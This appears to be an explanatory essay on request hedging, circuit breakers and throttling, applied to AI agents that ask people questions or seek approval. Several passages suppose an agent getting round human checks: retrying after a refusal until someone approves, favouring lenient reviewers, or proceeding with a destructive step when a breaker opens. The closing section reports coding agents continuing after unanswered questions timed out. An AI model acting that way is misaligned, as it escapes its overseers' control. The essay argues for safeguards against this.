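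*When Do Redundant Requests Reduce Latency?* (Shah, Lee and Ramchandran, 2013) proved which policy gives the lowest average latency when servers are fully busy. If a request that has already taken a long time is likely to take even longer, as in the last row, the client should send copies to every server. If a request gets closer to finishing as time passes, as in the second row, the client should send no copies. If service times are memoryless, copies help when cancellation is instant, but sending none is best when each cancellation takes the server any time.

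The computer scientist Kristen Gardner and colleagues also studied memoryless service times with instant cancellation. They proved that copies with independent service times don't reduce the load the servers can sustain, according to *Stability of Redundancy Systems with Processor Sharing* (2019). That paper analyses servers that divide their capacity among all current requests. When every copy needs the same amount of work, the maximum load those servers can sustain is divided by the number of copies, so three copies reduce it to a third.

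Results from Joshi and colleagues help explain when to use tied requests. They compare cancelling the other copy of a request as soon as one starts with waiting until one finishes. If a request gets closer to finishing as time passes, early cancellation always saves server time, and under high load it also reduces latency. If long service times tend to get even longer, letting both copies run is better. Google's file reads seem closer to the first case, because their remaining time varied much less once a server had started.

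Hedging adds far fewer requests than copying every request, but a fixed delay can overload the servers when load rises. In the memoryless model, the p95 latency at 20% load is 3.7 times the average service time. If the client sets its delay to that value and keeps it when load reaches 80%, 47% of requests will still be open when the delay expires. If the servers complete all the resulting copies, the load rises to 118% of capacity. Updating the delay to the current p95 would keep the share of copies near 5%.

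Bashir, Faisal and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Tail Latency via Safe and Simple Duplication*, saw the same problem on a small storage cluster. A hedging delay tuned for low load made the cluster unstable at high load, and its queues kept growing. They instead copied every request but gave the copies strictly lower priority. A server works on a copy only when no original is waiting, and interrupts it if an original arrives. Bashir and colleagues cite a proof by Gardner and colleagues that this never makes a request slower than it would be without copies, if servers take originals in order of arrival. In practice, servers still have to remove unneeded copies, because even waiting copies take up memory.

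### Hedging in current systems

Hedging is now a standard option in some widely used software. gRPC, a framework for calls between programs, lets developers set the delay before each copy of a request and allows at most five attempts in total, according to its guide *Request Hedging*. MongoDB's *Hedged Read Option* describes how the database could send a read to two replicas and use the first reply. MongoDB stopped hedging by default in version 8.0 and removed the option in 8.1.

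Instead of hedging, a client can try to predict which server will be slow. Heimdall, a small neural network, does this for pairs of solid-state drives that hold the same data, and sends a read to the other drive if it predicts a delay. *Predicting, Fast and Slow* (Bogdan, 2026) compared the logs of Heimdall and plain hedging on six pairs of workloads. Heimdall had the lower average latency on all six, but its p99.9 latency was 1.4 to 2.9 times as high. Prediction saves a little time on many reads, but hedging can still send a read to the second drive after a prediction turns out to be wrong. In Bogdan's own tests on 57 other workloads, Heimdall typically predicted that 52% of reads would be slow when only 30% were.

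Systems built on language models also have long latency tails. When several agents work in parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest, and *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (2026) studies this effect in tutoring software. MyHOAI's *A simple fix for LLM tail latency* describes how a company tested sending every language model request twice to avoid long silences on phone calls. This worked better than paying for a faster service tier, and it cut the slowest complete response from 9.8 seconds to 3.5. The sample was probably small, since the p99 and the slowest response were the same. MyHOAI says the method works when slow responses are rare and independent.

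The effect of copies on a language model's server also depends on how busy it is, because one graphics processor (GPU) can generate many answers at once. In tests of one model on one GPU, *Late but Valuable* (2026) found that going from one request at a time to about 50 raised total output from 39 to 938 tokens (pieces of words) per second. The estimated speed of each answer fell from 39 to 18 tokens per second, so a 300-token answer would take about 17 seconds instead of 8. A few extra copies would do little harm on a quiet server, but if every client sent them, all answers would slow down.

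Cancellation is also less effective than the simplest theory assumes. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested retries on an overloaded server running vLLM, a program for running language models. Requests that vLLM later cancelled made up 79–85% of the prompt text it processed. For about a quarter to a half of that work, the cancellation came too late because the GPU already had the instructions. The test used retries rather than hedged requests, but a cancelled hedge would waste work in the same way. Given Shah and colleagues' result, this waste is a reason not to send copies to a busy server.

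Some systems use copies to avoid failures as well as delays. For each step of an agent's work, the program in *HACO* (Li and Du, 2026) picks language models in different data centres until the estimated chance that at least one succeeds reaches a target, then starts them all at once. It returns the answer from the highest-ranked model that succeeds, even if a lower-ranked one finishes first. On a set of chart-drawing tasks, raising the target from 70% to 95% cut the share of failed steps from 1.87% to 0.17%, but used more tokens.

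The program assumes that failures are independent. Under that assumption, two models that each succeed 80% of the time have a 96% chance that at least one succeeds, which meets a 95% target. If their failures have a correlation of 0.2, the chance falls to about 93%, which misses the target. Two models from the same provider could easily have correlated failures, for example during an outage.

Copies of a request to a language model may also return different answers, even from the same model, so choosing the fastest can affect quality as well as speed. *First Finish Search* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) starts several attempts at a problem and keeps whichever finishes first. On competition mathematics and difficult science questions, shorter chains of reasoning were much more likely to be correct, so taking the first answer also improved accuracy. But this result depends on the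 task. If some attempts take longer because they check for a rare but serious error, keeping the first answer would systematically discard the more careful ones.

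## Sending one request to several people

An agent could also hedge its requests to people. If the developer hasn't said which database to change, the agent could ask a colleague the same question and use whichever answer comes first. Hedging works on servers partly because a server treats a request the same way whether or not another server has a copy, but people may act differently when they know others were asked. Someone who sees four other names on an email can assume that one of them will reply, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

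### Emails to one person or several

Barron and Yechiam tested this in 2002 by emailing 240 people at the Technion, an Israeli university. They posed as a student asking whether it had a biology faculty, and addressed each email to either one person or five. Hashout (2007) reports that 64% of lone recipients replied, compared with 50% of those in groups. Lone recipients were also twice as likely to send a "very helpful" answer with extra information. If half of the 240 people got each version, a gap this large in reply rates would occur by chance about 3% of the time.

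Blair, Thompson and Wuensch (2005), in *Electronic Helping Behavior*, varied the size of the group. They emailed 400 graduate students, again in the name of a fellow student, and asked for the web address of the university library. The email showed either no other recipients or 1, 14 or 49 invented ones, and its text mentioned the number. There were 100 students in each condition, and the researchers counted replies for two weeks:

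| Other recipients | Students who replied, out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 38 |
| 1 | 33 |
| 14 | 14 |
| 49 | 14 |

Replies dropped somewhere between one extra name and 14. Adding just one made no clear difference, and going from 14 to 49 made none at all. Blair and colleagues suggest that a person with one fellow recipient may doubt that the other person got the email, and that long lists look alike because many email programs show only the first 10 to 15 names. The students who replied were about equally helpful in large and small groups. *Diffusion of responsibility on social networking sites* (2015) found a similar levelling-off on an imitation social network.

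The effect depends on the request. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2004) that used the same four group sizes but asked people to fill in a survey, and found no difference in response. A survey needs many respondents, so even lone recipients probably assumed that the sender had asked others. In a survey experiment by Yechiam and Barron (2003), nearly 17% of people clicked the link when it came to them individually and 6% when it came through a mailing list. But mailing-list members who opened the survey were more likely to finish it, so the gap in completion was narrower, with about 6% of people contacted individually finishing the survey and 3% of those on the mailing list.

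An agent's question needs only one answer, so it is closer to the library request. But the students were answering a stranger, and colleagues who expect to work together again may feel more obliged to reply. *Be aware to care* (Van Bommel, Van Prooijen and colleagues, 2012) reports two online-forum experiments in which cues that made people feel accountable, such as a camera, even reversed the effect.

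### The chance that anyone replies

These experiments measured each recipient's chance of replying, but the agent needs to know the chance that anyone replies. Suppose a colleague who gets a question alone replies with probability 0.6, and that people reply or fail to reply independently:

| How the agent asks | Each person's chance of replying | Chance of at least one reply | People interrupted, on average |
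| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Five people together, strong diffusion | 0.1 | 0.41 | 5 |
| Five people together, weaker diffusion | 0.2 | 0.67 | 5 |
| One person, then a second if the first doesn't reply | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.4 |

Asking five people together works better than asking one person as long as each still replies more than about 17% of the time. Asking two people one after the other works better than either group request here and interrupts far fewer people, but the agent has to wait before asking the second.

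Individual reply rates fell when more people were asked, but not enough to make a group request less likely to get a reply than a request to one person. At the 50% reply rate Barron and Yechiam measured, five recipients would produce at least one reply 97% of the time. At Blair and colleagues' 14%, fifteen recipients would do so 90% of the time, compared with 38% for one person. Fifty recipients would almost certainly produce a reply, but on average seven people would reply, six of them unnecessarily. These figures are extrapolations, because the other names in the library emails were fictitious and no real group of fifteen received the request.

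Philpot, Liebst and colleagues give more direct evidence about groups in *Would I be Helped?*, which uses 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of the recordings, though on average only 3.8 of about 16 bystanders stepped in. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would help by 1.10, but the extra people may not have caused the extra help, because busy streets differ from quiet ones in other ways. The paper also cites a 2008 reanalysis by Stalder of earlier experiments, which found that larger groups gave help more often when bystanders were separated but knew of one another, a position much like that of email recipients.

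Markey (2000) found the opposite in chat rooms. As Blair and colleagues describe it, a researcher entered 400 rooms with 2 to 19 other people present and asked how to look up a user's profile. Help took longer to arrive when more people were present, but this relationship nearly disappeared when the researcher addressed one person by name. Markey did not assign room sizes at random either, and a question may scroll out of sight sooner in a busy room.

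A fight is urgent, and bystanders can see whether anyone has stepped in. A question about a database is more like the one in the chat room, because it looks minor and nobody can tell whether a colleague is already answering it. Asking a larger group will often improve the agent's chance of getting a reply, but it won't reliably get one quickly.

An agent could avoid diffusion of responsibility by sending each of the five people a separate message that doesn't mention the others. If each then replied with probability 0.6, there would be a 99% chance of at least one answer, but on average three people would answer a question that needed only one of them. Once they found out, they would have reason to think that somebody else was probably answering every later question from the agent.

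### Naming one member of a team

Programmers often ask a whole team to review a code change. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 12,500 programmers at Meta. For half of them, whenever they asked only a team, the software also assigned one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked highest for that change. This cut the time in review by 11.6%. Reviewers spent no less time looking at each change, and reviews that already had a named reviewer did not slow down. Of all the studies here, this is the closest to an agent's situation because it involved real approvals among colleagues, but its effect is much smaller than the one in the library emails.

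*Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) compared team and individual review requests for 66,318 changes to Mozilla's Firefox browser. After adjustment for factors such as the size of the change, team requests were accepted about three and a half hours sooner, which was negligible compared with the effect of how often the author had to revise the code. This is compatible with Meta's result, because Meta added a qualified person to a team request, while Mozilla's individual requests went to whomever the author picked, possibly the busiest expert.

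Shared queues can also be slower in hospitals. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* used emergency department records from 2007 to 2010 to compare a shared list of patients with a separate list for each doctor. Patients on a doctor's own list waited 9% less and their whole stay was 17% shorter, although in theory a shared list is faster because no patient waits for a busy doctor while another is free. Penn Today links the result to doctors taking more responsibility for patients who are already theirs.

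An agent that writes to a team should name one person and let the others see the question. If that person is away, a colleague can still answer it.

### When to ask the second person

Google's rule of sending a second copy of a request at the 95th percentile of response times (p95) works because a server's p95 is a few milliseconds. In the Enron emails that Kalman and colleagues measured, the p95 is between one and twelve days, and by then the agent's task has probably failed. Sending the copy at the median response time is quick, but it bothers a second person with half of all questions.

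Take the invented developer who answered 20 questions in between 1 and 480 minutes, and suppose a colleague always answers in 3 minutes:

| Wait before asking the colleague | Questions the colleague also gets | Longest wait for an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 minutes (median) | 9 of 20 | 6 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 3 of 20 | 13 minutes |
| 50 minutes (p95) | 1 of 20 | 53 minutes |

Six of the nine copies sent at the median would save two minutes or less. Waiting ten minutes still avoids the 50-minute and eight-hour waits and interrupts the colleague only three times. The best delay is therefore probably between the median and the p95, and the agent can choose it based on how many interruptions the colleague will accept.

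The colleague in the table is unrealistically reliable. Delays also coincide, because a team may share an office, a weekly meeting and a public holiday. A colleague in another time zone may therefore be a better second choice than the person at the next desk. Cancelling a copy of the request doesn't give a colleague back the ten minutes they have already spent reading the code.

### Colleagues are not replicas

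Unlike replicas, colleagues differ in what they know, how carefully they check and what they may decide. A database specialist may know that the payroll depends on a table that a new colleague thinks is unused. Rigby and colleagues saw the effect of such differences in knowledge when Meta began ranking less busy reviewers higher in its suggestions. People submitting changes then picked the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%, and looked further down the list for someone more experienced.

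If an agent asks several people for approval and takes the first reply, it selects whoever decides fastest. Suppose Ben approves most requests within a minute, while Ana opens the configuration file, takes fifteen minutes and finds a serious mistake in one request out of ten. If the agent asks both, Ben's answer nearly always arrives first, so Ana's check rarely counts. An agent that learned from response times would make this worse by sending Ben more and more of its questions.

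Faster reviews can still be careful. At Mozilla, changes sent to a team for review had 0.70 times the odds of later breaking a working feature as changes sent to an individual. If 27% of changes sent to an individual did so, about 21% of those sent to a team would. Kucera and colleagues suggest that reviewers who choose a change themselves may be better suited to it than those the author picks. They can't rule out that teams that use group requests write more reliable code. But a Mozilla reviewer who volunteers first still has to do the review, whereas an agent that takes the first finished answer rewards people for answering without doing the review.

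Accepting the first yes is more dangerous than accepting the first reply. If each reviewer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful request, an agent that asks until someone agrees will get approval 27% of the time with three reviewers and 41% of the time with five. The rule is realistic, since one acceptance is enough for a change to go ahead at Meta.

An agent can get around a refusal without intending to. If its retry code treats Ana's "no" as a failed request, it will ask Ben, the next person on the list, and he may approve. After a refusal, the agent should either go back to Ana with new information or ask someone with the authority to overrule her, quoting her reasons. If Ana doesn't reply, the agent is freer to ask Ben, because she may never have seen the question. But she may also be checking something that looked suspicious, so the agent should tell Ben that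 it asked Ana, and when.

An agent that picks its own reviewers can come to favour lenient ones, so the team should decide in advance who may approve what and who stands in for whom. Choosing randomly among qualified people, as at Meta, also helps prevent this.

### When two people answer differently

Suppose an agent asks which database customers use, and Ana answers "staging" while Ben answers "production". Because this is a question of fact, the agent should show each of them the other's answer and check what it can itself. Counting votes is a poor way to settle it, because three people who answered from memory could outvote one who looked it up.

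If the agent is asking for permission, a refusal should block the step until someone with authority over the matter decides. Delaying a harmless step is less serious than losing data, which a harmful step may cause. People without authority to decide can still provide information, so if a junior developer objects that the backup failed last night, the agent should tell the person who approved the change.

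The most common conflict is likely to be a quick yes followed by a slow no, because people need time to check a request and more time to find a problem with it. The agent can allow for this by doing reversible work first and waiting to make any permanent change until the second person has answered or handed over the decision. If the "no" arrives after the change, the agent should stop, tell both people and undo what it can. Every copy of the question should have the same identifier, as with the duplicated payment, so that a late answer reaches the right task.

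### Claiming a question from a shared queue

Tied requests, where the first server to start work cancels the other's copy, suit people better than hedged ones. The equivalent for people is a shared queue in which one person claims a question before working on it:

1. The agent posts the question where everyone with the right to decide can see it, and names one of them.
2. The named person, or a colleague if that person is busy, clicks "I'll take this".
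3. The program records the claim and withdraws the notification from everyone else.
4. If the claimant hasn't answered within a set time, or hands the question back, the program reopens it and shows who had it.

Claiming a question takes a second, so two people rarely work on the same one. It also makes one person responsible, as naming someone did in the chat rooms. Once someone has claimed a question, they can spend fifteen minutes on it without a faster colleague answering first. People watching the queue are still more likely to claim questions, so the list of people who may claim them has to be right.

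*Lessons Learned in Deploying a Multi-Agent Learning Support System*, by Greer, McCalla and colleagues, describes an early use of this approach with students at the University of Saskatchewan. Each student had a software agent, and when a student asked for help, the agents negotiated to find suitable helpers. At first the system looked for the single best helper, who had to be online and willing to chat, and students hardly used it. A later version notified the top five, connected the student with the first to accept and cancelled the other requests. In almost three weeks, 76 registered students made 86 requests. The new version also changed several other things, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the first-to-accept method helped.

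Some Mozilla teams reached a similar arrangement on their own. Kucera and colleagues found that reviewers had deleted the team's request on 3% of changes. Developers said they did this after someone picked up the review, to save the others time. Other teams leave the request in place so that everyone can still see the change. Leaving the request visible is safer for an agent's questions, because a person who claims a question can forget it, and a colleague who can still see it may notice.

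## Circuit breakers and retry overload

When a service is failing, every retry gives it more work. A circuit breaker is a switch in the client that stops requests to a failing service for a while, then sends a few to test whether it has recovered. An agent could use one to stop sending questions to a person who isn't answering. But the agent may then lose the only check on what it does next, whereas a breaker on a shopping site may only hide a panel of recommendations from a visitor.

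### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A service can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. Interference from other work then cuts its capacity to 600. Requests time out, clients send them again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000 but the load stays at 1,400, so requests keep timing out and clients keep resending them. As long as clients send everything twice, the service can catch up only if fewer than 500 new requests arrive each second, although it handled 700 before the interference.

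Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure starts with a trigger, such as the interference, and a sustaining effect, such as the retries, keeps it going after the trigger has gone. It can happen only if the system was already busy enough to be vulnerable. Huang and colleagues note that operators accept running systems this busy because it is efficient. If a database can answer 300 requests a second and a cache answers 90% of requests, the service can take 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times what it can handle. The reviewer who could handle 12 questions an hour and receives 10 is vulnerable in the same way.

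In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that handles 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client resends any request that has gone four steps without an answer. After a small surge in requests the server recovered, but after a larger one the backlog grew without limit. The server can handle 140 messages in four steps, so once the queue is well above 140, the client sends every new request at least twice and at least 60 messages arrive per step. The server then spends much of its time on retries of requests it has already answered.

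Exponential backoff prevented the failure in this simulation, but limiting the number of retries did not. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server handle first requests before retries, which also works and avoids the longer waits of backoff. Attaching a reminder to the original question has much the same effect, because the reminder doesn't delay anyone else's new question.

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports, found 21 failures that fit the pattern, and added one from Twitter. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. In over 55%, engineers recovered by cutting the load directly, for example by dropping requests. The failures most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were of this kind. Some of the reports were so vague that Huang and colleagues had to guess what sustained the failure, and companies publish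 reports mainly about severe incidents. The survey is good evidence that retries can prolong a serious outage, but we can't use it to estimate how often they do.

Effects other than retries can also sustain an overload. At Twitter, a load test filled a service's queue, which left less free memory. The program then spent more time clearing out unused memory, which slowed its work and lengthened the queue further. Huang and colleagues report that the success rate kept falling even after operators returned the load to its pre-test level, and recovered only after a restart.

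Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the problem was, because people in health care, operations research and control engineering already knew it well. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to try to predict the conditions under which a service is vulnerable to these failures.

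### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault that lasted less than three hours disrupted AWS's Northern Virginia data centres for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the times below, in Pacific time.

The original fault was in the automation that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Several copies of a program apply updates to these addresses. One copy checked that its update was newer than the current one, then ran into unusual delays. Meanwhile, a second copy applied a much newer update. The first copy, relying on its outdated check, then overwrote the new addresses with old ones. The second copy deleted the old update in a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The addresses disappeared at 11:48 PM, and engineers had restored them by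 2:25 AM.

By then, the fault had disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A program that manages EC2's physical machines holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes using DynamoDB. Leases expired during the fault, and when DynamoDB came back, the program had so many to renew that attempts timed out before they could finish. It put each failed attempt back in the queue and soon was making no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

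AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM, engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting the program on selected machines, which emptied its queues. By 5:28 AM, the program had renewed every lease. A backlog of network settings for new servers then took until 10:36 AM to clear. Engineers started relaxing the limits at 11:23 AM, and EC2 was back to normal at 1:50 PM.

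The collapse fits the definition of a "metastable failure", though AWS doesn't use the term. The trigger ended at 2:25 AM, but repeated attempts kept the overload going until engineers reduced the work. Repairing the original fault would probably not have ended the collapse. The later network delays look more like an ordinary backlog, which took hours to clear but didn't sustain itself.

### How a circuit breaker works

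A circuit breaker does automatically, at each client, part of what the AWS engineers did by hand. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the idea. The names of its three states come from electrical wiring, where current flows through a closed circuit:

- **Closed:** requests go through, and the breaker keeps track of failures.
- **Open:** the breaker blocks every request and immediately returns an error to the program that made it.
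- **Half-open:** after a pause, the breaker lets a test request through. If it succeeds, the breaker closes. If it fails, the breaker opens again.

According to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the pause gives the failing system time to recover. The breaker also keeps the client from tying up memory and connections while waiting for replies that won't come.

Fowler's simplest circuit breaker opens after five failures in a row, and any success resets the count to zero. He suggests a more sophisticated breaker could use the failure rate instead, or set different thresholds for different errors, such as 10 for timeouts but only 3 for failed connections. Some errors are a normal part of the work and shouldn't count.

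Hystrix, a Java library by Netflix (2012), uses the failure rate to decide when to open the breaker. Apache Camel's *Hystrix EIP* guide lists its default settings. The breaker opens if at least 20 requests finished in the last 10 seconds and at least 50% of them failed. A request that takes more than 1 second counts as a failure. Once open, the breaker waits 5 seconds before allowing a test request.

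Suppose a shopping site asks a recommendation service for suggestions four times a second:

| Time | Event | Breaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12:00:00 | The service starts returning errors | Closed |
| 12:00:05 | 20 of the last 40 requests have failed, which is 50% | Opens |
| 12:00:10 | One test request goes through and fails | Stays open |
| 12:00:12 | The service recovers, but the site can't tell | Open |
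| 12:00:15 | A second test succeeds | Closes |

Between 12:00:05 and 12:00:15, the service gets two requests from this site instead of 40. When the breaker closes, it clears its statistics, so it needs 20 new requests, or five seconds of traffic, before it can open again. If the site sent only one request a second, at most 10 requests would finish in any 10-second window, and the breaker would never open even if all of them failed.

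### Amazon's objection

Amazon warns that circuit breakers can make recovery much slower and give a system two modes of behaviour, which are difficult to test. It prefers token buckets, which limit only retries.

In the example, the site kept blocking requests for three seconds after the service had recovered. The breaker works less well when a service fails only some of the time. If 60% of requests fail at random, the breaker soon opens and blocks the 40% that would have succeeded. Each test then has a 40% chance of closing it, so it stays open for 12.5 seconds on average. After it closes, it usually opens again within about five seconds. Overall, only about one request in eight gets a good reply, compared with four in ten without a breaker. The site also keeps switching between almost no traffic and full traffic. The reduced traffic may be worthwhile if the service is overloaded, but it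 doesn't help if the errors come from a damaged data file.

Two automatic protections went wrong during the AWS outage. AWS's support site was designed to bypass an account-data system whenever that system failed to respond successfully. During the outage the system responded, but with invalid data, so the bypass didn't work and customers couldn't open support cases.

In the other example, a health-check system tested servers whose network settings hadn't arrived yet. Some checks failed although the servers were healthy, so the system took those servers out of service, then restored them when the next check succeeded. The switching overloaded the health-check system and triggered an automatic response that removed more capacity. At 9:36 AM, engineers turned that response off and healthy servers returned to use. AWS is now adding a limit on how much capacity these checks can remove. A circuit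 breaker can make a similar mistake if it treats a whole service as down after a few failed requests.

Netflix has stopped developing Hystrix, though it still uses it in existing applications. It now focuses on limits that adapt to a program's current performance instead of settings chosen in advance. Netflix says the ideas behind Hystrix are still valuable, so the change is evidence against fixed thresholds more than against circuit breakers.

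### Google's adaptive throttling

A client can also reduce its requests gradually. Google's *Handling Overload* explains that even rejecting requests takes up a server's time, so an overloaded server may spend most of its effort on rejections. With adaptive throttling, each client counts the requests its own program tried to make in the last two minutes, and how many the server accepted. It then drops each new request, without sending it, with probability:

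- max(0, (requests − K × accepts)/(requests + 1))

Google generally sets K to 2, so a client drops nothing until the server has accepted fewer than half of its requests. A lower K makes the client cut back sooner:

| Accepted, out of 100 requests | Share dropped, K = 2 | Share dropped, K = 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0% | 1% |
| 50 | 0% | 45% |
| 40 | 20% | 55% |
| 20 | 59% | 77% |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |

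Requests that the client drops still count in the formula, so with K = 2 the client settles at sending about twice as many requests as the server accepts. Half of them are wasted, but they let the client notice quickly when the server recovers. Because of the 1 in the denominator, the probability of dropping a request never reaches 100%, so a few requests still go out even if the server has rejected everything. Google reports that the method keeps traffic stable even during large overloads.

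Adaptive throttling avoids the abrupt switching of a circuit breaker, and each client needs only its own records. An agent using it with K = 2 would withhold 59% of new questions from a person who had answered 20 of its last 100.

### Too few questions to judge by

With Hystrix's default settings, an agent that asks three questions a day would never stop asking, because it never sends 20 questions in 10 seconds. If the agent instead tracked its last 20 questions, the record would take seven working days to fill. If a developer who had answered all 20 then went on leave, the failure rate would reach 50% after ten unanswered questions, on the fourth day. A developer who took only three days off would return to nine unanswered questions, and the breaker would still be closed.

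Google warns that adaptive throttling may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally. Recovery would be especially slow for an agent. If the developer has answered 20 of the last 100 questions and now answers every question the agent sends, the agent still withholds more than half of its questions at first, and each of those counts as unanswered. The agent would stop withholding questions only after about 70 more, or 23 working days at three a day. For requests to a server, with a record covering two minutes, the same recovery takes about 80 seconds.

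Ten agents that share one record ask 30 questions a day between them, so they can gather 20 observations within the first day. With a shared record, they could also tell that the developer is overloaded when each agent has seen only one or two late answers.

Counting failures in a row, as in Fowler's example, is simpler for a single agent. If someone answers 90% of questions within four working hours and the misses are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is 1 in 1,000. But misses usually aren't independent. Three questions sent at 17:40, 17:45 and 17:50 on a Friday may all go unanswered because the developer left at 17:30, so they should count as one miss. Three separate half-days when the developer was at work but didn't answer would be much better evidence that something is wrong.

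The agent also has to decide what counts as a failure. Google's formula counts explicit rejections from a server that has run out of capacity. The closest human equivalents are an out-of-office message or "I'm too busy for this today", and either gives the agent a better reason to pause than silence does.

A "no" should count as a successful reply, or the agent could stop consulting the reviewer who most often finds problems with its plans.

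Hystrix can safely send a test request every five seconds, but an agent that did the same with a person could keep sending reminders while they were asleep. The agent should wait until the person is next due at work, then ask a question that is useful and quick to answer.

### What the agent does when it stops asking

When a breaker is open, the client needs a fallback, something to do in place of the blocked request. Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*, a guide for Java developers, suggests fixed data or "a sensible empty value". An empty list is fine for a shop's recommendation panel, since the shop loses at most a few sales.

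An agent that needs permission has no sensible empty value to fall back on. Suppose it asks whether it may delete an old customer table, gets no answer and opens its breaker. If its fallback is to proceed, it deletes the table while the person supervising it is absent or overloaded. An agent could cause this unintentionally by asking a reviewer so many trivial questions that the reviewer falls behind. The breaker would then open, and the agent could carry out its riskiest steps without review.

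Fowler mentions a better model, in which a shop queues a credit card authorisation to deal with later. An agent can similarly hold the action that needs approval, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, and report that it has stopped asking.

The hold should not depend on the breaker. For example, the program that changes the production database could require a recorded approval with the right identifier, whatever state the breaker is in. A badly chosen threshold could then delay a change but never authorise one. This also answers much of Amazon's objection about testing, because the agent already holds the action whenever it waits for an answer, and an open breaker doesn't change that.

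Holding can also do harm. If the agent stops halfway through a database change, customers may be unable to log in until someone answers, so the agent should get approval before it starts any step it can't safely leave unfinished. For urgent cases, such as a disk about to fill up, the team should choose in advance a second person to contact and a limited action the agent may take on its own, such as pausing the job that is writing the data.

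Meanwhile, the agent can write tests, read documentation or rehearse the change on a copy of the database. It shouldn't start work that depends on approval, because a refusal would waste that work, and the prospect of waste could pressure the reviewer to agree. When approval arrives, the agent has to check that it still applies. The AWS program caused an outage by relying on a check that had been correct when it started. Similarly, a developer who approves deleting a table on Monday may not know that another team started using it over the weekend.

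The report matters because a developer who gets no questions from the agent for two days may assume that it needed no help. Fowler recommends logging every change in a breaker's state, and Spring Cloud lists open breakers on a status page. An agent could send one message to whoever assigned the task, through a different channel from the one where its questions went unanswered: "Ana has not answered since Tuesday at 10:00. The production change is on hold. Tests are continuing. I will not send Ana more questions until she replies."

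### Who closes the breaker

Hystrix closes its breaker after one successful test. An agent can resume its questions under much the same rule. If Ana answers one question, she is probably back, and if she isn't, the worst likely result is an unwanted message. She should also be able to close the breaker herself, or open it by telling the agent to ask nothing until Thursday. Fowler likewise wants staff to be able to open and close breakers by hand.

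But the agent shouldn't send Ana everything it held back as soon as she answers. AWS took almost two and a half hours to lift its limits on EC2, and early in its recovery it cleared old work from the queues. The agent should likewise withdraw questions that no longer matter, then send the rest as one list.

Closing the breaker only allows the agent to ask again. The actions on hold still need an answer from someone with the authority to give it, who may be Ana, her stand-in or her manager. The agent should not be able to remove the approval requirement, whether by changing the breaker's settings or letting a timer run out.

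### Optional advice and required approval

A breaker is much less risky when the agent only wants advice. If it asks whether to call a new column "customer_id" or "client_id" and gets no answer, it can pick one, record the choice and change it later. Approval of a change to production needs stricter rules:

| | Optional advice | Required approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| During a pause | Choose an option that is easy to reverse | Hold the action |
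| Questions the agent may drop | Any | None, though it can stop sending reminders |
| What lets the agent go ahead | Its own judgement | A yes from someone with the authority to approve it |

New requests for approval should therefore go on a list that the reviewer can open even while the breaker is blocking notifications. Google's formula would be a poor way to choose which questions to withhold, because it picks them at random. At a rate of 59%, it would probably withhold the one question about production.

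The agent should also keep separate records for minor and important questions. Suppose a developer ignores 12 of 15 questions about column names because the answers don't matter. If the agent counts those ignored questions when deciding whether to send a request to change production, it may withhold the one question the developer would have answered. Google keeps separate throttling statistics for each of four levels of importance, and its overloaded servers reject the least important requests first. But an out-of-office message should pause notifications for both kinds of question.

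The agent shouldn't decide which questions are optional, because it could then proceed without a required approval by calling it advice. The team can instead require approval for any action that changes production, however the agent words its question. For example, if the agent asks "Which database should I change?" and one possible answer is the database that live customers use, it needs an answer before it changes that database, even though the question sounds like a request for information.

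## Timers on questions to users in coding agents

In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor discovered that these coding agents sometimes stopped waiting for users to answer a question and carried on without the answer. Each agent can show a panel with one or more questions, usually with suggested answers and room to type a different one.

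### Cursor's false skips

In April, a Cursor user left a panel of four questions open overnight. After about 44 seconds, Cursor sent the model the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", and the agent continued without answers. Cursor sends the same message when someone clicks "Skip", so it didn't show whether the user had skipped the questions or the time had run out.

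Baillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, reports eight further tests over about 15 hours. Every unanswered panel ended with the same skip message, after between 18 minutes and 3 hours 17 minutes. A panel with two questions lasted 18 minutes in one run and 2 hours 20 minutes in the next, so the number of questions didn't explain the delay. Once, the skip came while Baillie was typing, and the answers never reached the agent.

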